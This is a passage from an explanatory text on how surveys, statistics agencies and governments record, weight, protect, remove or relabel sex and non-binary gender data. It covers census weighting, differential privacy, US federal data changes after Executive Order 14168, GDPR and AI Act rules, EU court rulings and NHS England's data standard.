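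The team applied two of the methods to the Poverty Tracker, a survey of New Yorkers. In 2020 its telephone sample had 833 women, 652 men and seven people who chose another gender. Removing the seven gave a poverty rate of 23.65 percent, and dividing the population gave 23.55 percent. The difference was negligible, since the standard error was 1.72 points in both cases.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that researchers in this position can decide on ethical grounds, and they chose to keep the seven people. Their reasoning is convincing for the citywide rate, but the similarity of the two results doesn't show whether non-binary New Yorkers are unusually poor. With equal weights, seven people in a sample of 1,492 would change the rate by less than half a percentage point, whatever their incomes. The researchers withheld the estimate for the seven to protect their privacy, though they suggest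 that such figures can help a survey team plan internally.

They also had no good figure for the non-binary share of the city's population, so they assumed it matched the share in their sample. On gender alone, this gives non-binary people an average weight, a shortcut they criticise in the same paper. If non-binary people were less likely than others to answer the telephone, the weights would not correct for it.

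In the team's simulations, no method was best for every purpose. Accurate models of how sex and gender relate gave unbiased averages for the whole population, but one of them produced considerable bias in the separate averages for males and females. The simulated differences between genders were very large, so the bias in most real surveys would probably be smaller.

### When the census does record gender

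The difficulty remains even with better population figures. Canada's long census form goes to about a quarter of the population, and statisticians weight the responses to match the full count. Imbrogno (2024), in *Including Non-Binary Gender in the Calibration Strategy*, explains why Statistics Canada did not adjust the 2021 weights to match the number of non-binary people.

Suppose an area has four non-binary people and the long form reaches three of them. Each would normally have a weight of about four, so the three would count as 12 people, and the agency would have to cut their weights by two-thirds to match the actual four. The weights apply to whole households, so this would also reduce the influence of their relatives and flatmates. In another area, the long form might reach only one of 12 non-binary people, and that person's household would need a very large weight. Such extreme weights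 make other estimates less stable.

Imbrogno proposes matching the non-binary total for a whole province, where chance differences between areas partly cancel out. In 500 simulated samples based on data from British Columbia, this made estimated counts of non-binary people more precise but made little difference to the precision of averages. When Imbrogno wrote, Statistics Canada was still evaluating the method for the 2026 census.

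### When exclusion is defensible

Excluding a small group is easiest to defend when the researcher wants a result for the whole population and the group is too small to change it much. Suppose a developer removes the 14 non-binary people from a test set of 10,000, and the model's error rate on the other 9,986 is 5 percent. The rate for all 10,000 would be 4.99 percent if the model were right about all 14, and 5.13 percent if it were wrong about all of them. The developer can publish this range to show that the exclusion hardly affects the overall figure.

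Exclusion can also be reasonable in a study that compares only men and women, or when publishing a result would identify someone. Convenience is a weaker reason, because inviting people to give a third answer and then discarding their records wastes their time. Kennedy and Andrew Gelman removed such respondents in an earlier study, which Kennedy and colleagues now call inappropriate.

A researcher who excludes people should report how many and why, counting those who chose "non-binary" separately from those who skipped the question. Published studies that remove people during genetic quality checks do not always report the reasons separately. The researcher should also limit the conclusions to the people who remain. A developer who removes all 14 non-binary people can say that the model works about equally well for men and women, but not that it works equally well for every gender.

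Even the number of exclusions can identify someone. If a study of 30 employees at a named company reports that it excluded one non-binary person, colleagues may know who that is. It would be safer to report "fewer than five exclusions" for all reasons combined.

### Re-identification

A small cell in a table can reveal a person's gender or other facts about them. Suppose a table for a town shows one non-binary resident, with an income in the lowest band. A neighbour who knows that the person is non-binary learns their income band, and someone who already knows the person's income and age may learn their gender.

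Random reassignment prevents this only if the original categories stay out of related tables. If one table gave the number of men in a town and another the number of Men+, a reader could subtract one from the other. Approved researchers at Statistics Canada's secure data centres can see both versions of the gender variable but, according to Girard and Ménard, may use only one in their results. Researchers also may not create their own random version, because differences between versions would show where non-binary people had moved from one category to the other.

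Data that do not mention gender identity can also put people at risk. In *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*, Flaxman and Keyes (2025) simulated an attack on the US census, which asks about sex but not gender identity. The simulated attacker reconstructed individual records from the published tables of 2010 and 2020, linked records that seemed to describe the same child, and looked for changes in the recorded sex.

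The simulation covered 3,095,857 Texas residents who were under eight in 2010. It assumed that 0.2 percent were trans and would have a different sex recorded in 2020, and that 23 percent would still live at the same address. That left 1,424 trans young people at risk.

| Protection | Trans young people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 657 |
| Swapping 5% of records in both censuses | 605 |
| Swapping in 2010, TopDown in 2020 | 194 |

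Swapping exchanges some records between places, while TopDown, the system the Census Bureau used for its 2020 data, adds random noise to the counts. Flaxman and Keyes found that TopDown gave the greatest protection achievable against this attack. Their results depend on their assumptions, but they show that leaving gender identity off a form does not always keep it private.

### What noise does to small counts

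TopDown relies on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the published results can depend on any one person. This limit is called epsilon. Lowering epsilon adds noise, which increases privacy but reduces accuracy (National Academies, *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications*, 2025).

One common method draws the noise for each count from a Laplace distribution with a spread of 1 divided by epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.5, 95 percent of the draws fall between about −6 and 6. Noise of that size would hardly change a count of 10,000 men, but a count of 14 non-binary people could easily become 8 or 20, and a count of 3 errors among them could become 9 or a negative number.

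Replacing negative counts with zero makes a table look more sensible but biases its totals upward. If 1,000 small areas had no non-binary residents, about half would receive positive noise. Setting the negative values to zero would then make the areas appear to have about 1,000 non-binary people in total. If the publisher leaves the negative values in, the errors roughly cancel out when a researcher adds up the areas.

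A publisher can also add noise once to the national count instead of separately to every area's count. Noise that makes a count of 14 unreliable would change Canada's count of 41,355 non-binary people by about 0.01 percent. This loses local detail, but for such a small group, noise would have obscured most of it anyway.

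## Government rules on which categories may be recorded

A statistics agency that merges non-binary people into a larger category still has their original answers. Governments can go further by banning a question, withholding or renaming the answers, or requiring a different question. Developers who use public data are then limited to what governments still collect and release.

### Executive Order 14168

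*Executive Order 14168*, which President Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025, defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person who, at conception, belongs to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell (the egg), and a male as a person who, at conception, belongs to the sex that produces the small one. Under the order, federal forms that ask for someone's sex must offer only those two answers and must not ask for gender identity. Agencies must also write "sex" instead of "gender" when applying sex-based rules.

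The administration gives two main reasons. It wants to keep males out of spaces reserved for women, such as domestic abuse shelters, and it argues that science and public trust depend on policies that reflect biological fact. It considers gender identity too subjective a basis for identifying people.

The order's definition of sex is hard to use in a dataset because nobody records a person's sex at conception. Data collectors have to rely on a birth certificate or the person's answer.

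The order does not explain how to classify someone like Sam, who has XY chromosomes and internal testes but whose birth certificate says "female". The State Department later wrote that "rare disorders of sexual development do not constitute a third sex", which rules out an intersex category but does not settle whether to record Sam as male or female.

### Questions removed from surveys

In *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, Bouton and Redfield (2026) compared questionnaires from before and after the order. They work at the Williams Institute, a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, that studies law and policy affecting LGBT people. By late January 2026 they had identified about 360 federal data collections that had dropped a question or answer option on gender identity or sexual orientation. They had direct evidence for 344 and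 inferred the other 16 from signs such as missing results.

Most of the removals involved gender identity, which 338 collections stopped recording. Fifteen collections dropped "intersex" as an answer, usually to the question about sex assigned at birth. Sixty-two removed a measure of sexual orientation, although the order did not require them to.

| Survey | Change |
|---|---|
| National Health Interview Survey | Gender identity question removed |
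| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | Census Bureau asked to delete gender identity questions |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Gender identity question removed and birth sex question reworded |
| National Youth Tobacco Survey | Sexual orientation answers reduced to "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual" |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Gender identity removed as a personal characteristic but kept as a possible motive for hate crime |

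A spokesperson for the health survey's sponsor confirmed that the order was the reason for its change, according to NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights*. The Census Bureau made its request less than a month after the order and gave the same reason, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

The drug survey's new wording could make its data on sex less accurate. The survey used to ask, "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" and now asks, "Are you male or female?" A trans woman who answered "male" to the old question might well answer "female" to the new one. The order requires agencies to record biological sex, but the old question measured it more precisely.

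In March 2025 the crime survey's managers proposed to stop asking victims whether an offender had targeted them over their gender identity. They dropped the proposal two months later because Congress had made gender identity a ground for hate crime in 2009 and required statistics on such crimes. Most of the other questions had no such legal protection.

### How the changes happened so quickly

US agencies need approval from the White House budget office to change a survey, and large changes normally require a public comment period. In February 2025 the budget office told agencies that they could make many of the changes under the order without a comment period. Bouton and Redfield found that agencies made 300 of the changes this way and only 34 through the formal process.

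If a form had only the answers "male" and "female", an agency could replace "gender" with "sex" in the question without seeking approval. Bouton and Redfield did not count these edits because the changes removed no information about LGBT people. Agencies could also delete a whole question if the survey had more than one on sex or gender, which treats the two questions in the two-step method as duplicates.

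### Answers collected and then withheld

The Education Department's Civil Rights Data Collection covers nearly every U.S. public school. Its questionnaire for the 2023–2024 school year included "nonbinary" as a gender, and schools received it a month before Trump took office. Lurye (2026) reports in *Trump administration scrubs gender-based bullying data from school civil rights survey* that when the department released the results in September 2026, it replaced every figure on non-binary students with the code "Suppressed in Compliance with Executive Order". It also withheld the number of bullying allegations related to gender identity.

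The department did this in all 37 files it released, according to WNYC's *Federal civil rights data about students is finally out*. The U.S. Department of Education's *Mandatory Civil Rights Data Collection* (2025) had already announced that the department would retire the non-binary category.

The missing figures would have covered only part of the country, because only districts that already kept such data had to report them, and about 1,800 of more than 13,000 did. Those districts may differ from the rest, so the figures could not have given a national rate of bullying, but they could still have shown which schools had received many complaints.

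Users can at least see from the code that something is missing. A developer who replaces it with zero, as some data-cleaning scripts do with text in numeric columns, would create a dataset that shows no non-binary students and no bullying of them.

### "Gender" becomes "sex"

Agencies also edited data they had already published. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) describes a Veterans Affairs file on health care that veterans used in 2021. The department published the file in 2022 and left it unchanged until 5 March 2025, when someone renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same change in the file's title and description. The log that should list such changes was still empty on 1 May.

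Freilich and Kesselheim, whose article appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet*, compared federal health datasets with archived copies. The forum post *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025) quotes their counts:

- They examined 232 datasets and found substantial alterations in 114 (49 percent).
- In 106 of the 114, "gender" had become "sex".
- Only 15 of the 114 had a note or log entry about the change.

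The other 99 had no notice, so users could discover the change only by finding an older copy. Freilich told The Journalist's Resource that this lack of transparency was a particular concern. The sample consisted of health datasets, so the 49 percent figure does not apply to federal data in general.

The agencies did not explain the edits. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that the agencies made them to comply with the order, which is likely given the timing and the words involved. Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the numbers as well as the labels.

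### Why the new label damages the data

Renaming a column changes which question later users think people answered. Suppose a survey asked 100,000 people for their gender, and 200 trans women answered "female" and 100 trans men answered "male". The agency then renames the column "sex" without changing the answers. Under the order's definition, those 300 entries are wrong, although all 300 people answered the original question correctly.

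A developer who wants to send reminders about prostate screening might select everyone whose sex is "male". This would include the 100 trans men and leave out the 200 trans women, most of whom have a prostate. With the old label, a careful developer would have known to look for another column.

The error also affects comparisons. If next year's survey records the same people's sex at birth, the recorded number of women will fall by 100 although nobody has changed. If a researcher links the file to one that records birth sex, 300 people will have conflicting entries, and a standard quality check may remove them.

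Some of the new column names may be more accurate than the old ones. A column called "gender" may always have contained sex copied from an administrative record, as often happens in hospitals. But an agency can confirm this only by checking how it collected the data. It should then log the correction and keep the old version, so that people who used the earlier file can tell what changed.

After the UK Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the meaning of "sex", the UK's Office for National Statistics said in reply to a freedom of information request that it could not change its earlier data, because it could not change the basis on which it had collected them.

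### The courts and the position in late 2026

US courts have restored some data but have not overturned the order's definition of sex. In February 2025, in a case brought by the physicians' group Doctors for America, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., told health agencies to put back web pages and datasets they had taken down. In July the judge ruled the removals unlawful. Agencies restored most of the missing data, but the *Lancet* article shows that a restored file could have altered labels.

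In November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the State Department put sex at birth on new passports while a lawsuit continued. The majority compared this to printing the holder's country of birth. The ruling means that the passport database mixes two definitions, because applicants could choose M, F or X for themselves from 2022, and those passports remain valid until they expire.

Federal data collection was still shrinking in the autumn of 2026. As of its October update, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 375 datasets, parts of datasets and tools, on all subjects, that agencies had ended since January 2025. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reports a proposal to stop asking about race in the census. Without census figures on race by surname and area, researchers could not update the method that US regulators have used to estimate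 borrowers' race.

### What EU law treats as sensitive

The EU does not define sex for every form in its member states. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restricts what organisations may do with personal data. Article 9 lists the special categories:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data used to identify someone
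- health data
- data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation

An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sex, gender identity and intersex status are not on the list, so a column that records whether someone is a man, a woman or non-binary is usually ordinary personal data. The organisation still needs a lawful reason to keep it, but does not need an Article 9 exception.

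Related information can still fall under Article 9. A diagnosis of gender dysphoria or a hormone prescription is health data, and an intersex person's chromosome test is genetic data. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation.

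It is less clear whether Article 9 covers a pair of columns for birth sex and gender identity. Together they reveal who is trans, but being trans is neither an illness nor a sexual orientation. A cautious organisation would treat the pair as sensitive anyway.

### The AI Act's exception for finding bias

A developer who wants to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages gay or Black applicants needs data that Article 9 normally forbids. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem in Article 10(5). It lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, process special category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

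1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
4. No other organisation receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
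6. The provider records why it needed the data.

These conditions reduce the risk of a leak but make some tests harder. For example, a company cannot simply give the file to an outside auditor. If it deletes its labels after fixing one version of a model, it may have to collect them again to test the next.

Even under the exception in Article 10(5), a company that never asked applicants about their sexual orientation has to ask them or find volunteers to get labels. The exception may not be needed for data on whether people are trans or non-binary, because it covers only special category data, which does not clearly include gender identity.

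In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the exception as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to AI systems that are not high-risk and to deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else built. It also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary". In May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal that kept the wider scope but restored "strictly necessary".

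The wider scope matters because a bank or employer often has better data on the people affected than the company that built its software. It also means many more organisations may hold sensitive labels, which is a good reason to keep the stricter wording.

### Mousse: a ticket does not need a title

Two EU Court of Justice rulings from 2025 apply the GDPR's ordinary rules to gender data. In January the court decided a case brought by Mousse, a French association that campaigns against anti-LGBT discrimination. The case concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets online and required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame".

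The company said it needed the title to address customers politely. The court replied that a company can write to people without assuming their gender, so the title was not indispensable to selling a ticket. The company also mentioned night trains with compartments reserved for women. The court said this could justify asking passengers on those trains, but not everyone.

The court also ruled that the company could not rely on its own legitimate interest in the data if it had not told customers what that interest was, or if their rights outweighed it, for instance because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

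The ruling requires a purpose for each gender field but does not ban such fields. This is close to Thornton and colleagues' advice to identify what a study needs before asking. A company that wants to compare how it treats men and women would have to justify that purpose separately and tell its customers about it. A compulsory title would also be a poor label for that comparison, because a non-binary customer has to choose a wrong answer to buy a ticket.

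### Deldits: accuracy depends on the purpose

The second ruling, Deldits, came in March 2025. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian trans man in 2014 because of persecution related to his gender identity, but its asylum register listed him as female. He asked for a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The authorities refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

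The court said that the accuracy of data depends on why an organisation collected them. If the register's purpose was to identify him, the relevant fact appeared to be the gender he lived in, not the one assigned at birth. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but may not demand proof of surgery. Hungary also could not refuse on the grounds that it had no procedure for legally changing gender.

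The same reasoning could support an entry of "female" in a medical column that explicitly records sex at birth, so the ruling does not make gender identity the right value for every field. It does conflict with a rule that gives "sex" one meaning in all government files, regardless of their purpose.

Corrections make a register more accurate for the people in it, but they can make it harder to use for research because most entries will still come from birth records while a few will reflect gender identity.

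### England's new field for sex at birth

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has moved towards recording birth sex, but it still records gender identity. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* (2026), which sets out the information that health and care providers may share about a patient, replaced its "Sex" and "Gender" items in April. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB, 2026) published a matching data model.

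| Item | What it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth (observed) | Physical sex found by examination at birth | Mandatory, with exactly one value |
| Administrative gender | The gender in the national patient database | Read-only, and due for replacement |
| Gender identity | What the patient states | May be empty |
| Pronouns | What the patient states | May be empty |

The standard covers information that systems share, so "mandatory" is weaker than it sounds. The campaign group Christian Institute reported in *NHS embeds biological sex in core data* that recording biological sex on patient records had become compulsory. In October 2025, before the new version, a health minister said that the standard was "not in itself a formal information standard" (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*). A hospital can therefore have old records with no entry for sex at birth, and the new version does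 not add the missing entries.

The new label also does not mean that anyone observed the value. If a patient has no health record from birth, the patient or someone acting for them can state it, so an immigrant's "observed" sex may be self-reported decades after birth.

The guidance in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* allows gender identity to be recorded only if the patient has one and wants it on file, and a clinician decides that recording it is appropriate. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a patient with an empty field is cisgender. Because the field will reflect clinicians' decisions as well as patients' answers, it will be a poor basis for counting trans patients.

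### The dispute over the NHS change

According to Merron, the NHS began separating its sex and gender items in response to the Sullivan review and to clinical safety risks. Victoria Keilthy, an NHS manager quoted by the Christian Institute, argues that clinicians must know a patient's sex because it affects the diagnosis and treatment of very many conditions. A clearly defined field would also remove much of the confusion that Albert and Delano found in medical datasets, but it would not settle which formula clinicians should use to estimate a trans man's kidney function.

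The campaign group TransActual argues in *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026) that the change will worsen trans people's care and that the NHS did not consult affected patients. The release notes say that the old items were removed "following consultation", and Merron mentions work with clinicians, medical colleges and patient groups. Both accounts could be true, because the NHS may have consulted organisations without asking the patients whose records will change.

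The NHS warns that showing sex at birth beside either of the gender items could reveal that a patient is trans, and it lists the psychological harm this could cause as a safety hazard. It advises software suppliers to limit who can see such records. NHS guidance from February 2026 had also offered the option of leaving out the sex field. Systems that follow the new version must include it, so patients' privacy now depends on how well each supplier controls access.

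### When companies do not know what the law allows

Many companies collect less data than the law allows. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness, many of them in industry. The interviewees often could not get the demographic data that most tests for bias require.

Some of them had no access to personal data, while others worked in fields where the law required companies to collect it and check for discrimination. In the United States, for example, large employers must report the race and sex of their staff. Where no such rule applied, lawyers and privacy teams often decided whether to collect the data, which they saw as a legal risk.

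This caution is understandable for a company. A company that holds data on race or sexual orientation must protect them, and a test that finds discrimination may produce evidence for a lawsuit. A company that never runs the test avoids both, but its customers remain exposed to any bias the test would have found. An exception such as Article 10(5) removes some of the legal doubt but gives a reluctant company no reason to test for bias.

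The interviews predate the AI Act. The 38 volunteers are not a representative sample, so the interviews do not show how common each obstacle is. Interviewees were unsure how to define the categories, how to obtain meaningful consent and whether a private company should infer which group a person belongs to, and Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply collect more data.

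### Should the category be on record at all?

The argument for recording these categories is that nobody can prove or correct a harm that does not appear in the data. Lauren Bouton of the Williams Institute told Lurye that the government could have used the withheld school figures to find schools where students bullied non-binary classmates and required those schools to act. Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025), in *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, argue that a government can suppress data to support its policies. Their example is restrictions on gun-violence research, which public health officials believed were meant to discourage agencies from gathering evidence of harm.

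The case against recording is that promises about how data will be used can be withdrawn after people have given the data. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census. The Census Bureau gave the army small-area counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan their forced removal to camps. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson showed in 2007 that the bureau had also handed over names and addresses in Washington, D.C., in 1943. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent serious harm, because the counts alone had already caused it.

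Recent events in the United States strengthen both arguments. Students and schools supplied data on non-binary students under one administration, and the next administration withheld the figures from the public. Withholding them did not remove the information from government or school files, so the students still faced most of the risk without the possible benefit of the data.

The risk depends heavily on whether a record can be traced to a person. A voluntary survey without names can measure discrimination against trans people across a country, while a permanent marker in every patient's or employee's file creates a list that a later government could demand. Such a survey is usually better for measuring how a group is treated. A named record makes sense when it benefits the person, for example by ensuring they get the right screening reminder.

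In a country that prosecutes gay people, even an anonymous survey may put respondents at risk. Developers working there may have to accept not knowing how well their system works for the people most exposed to harm.
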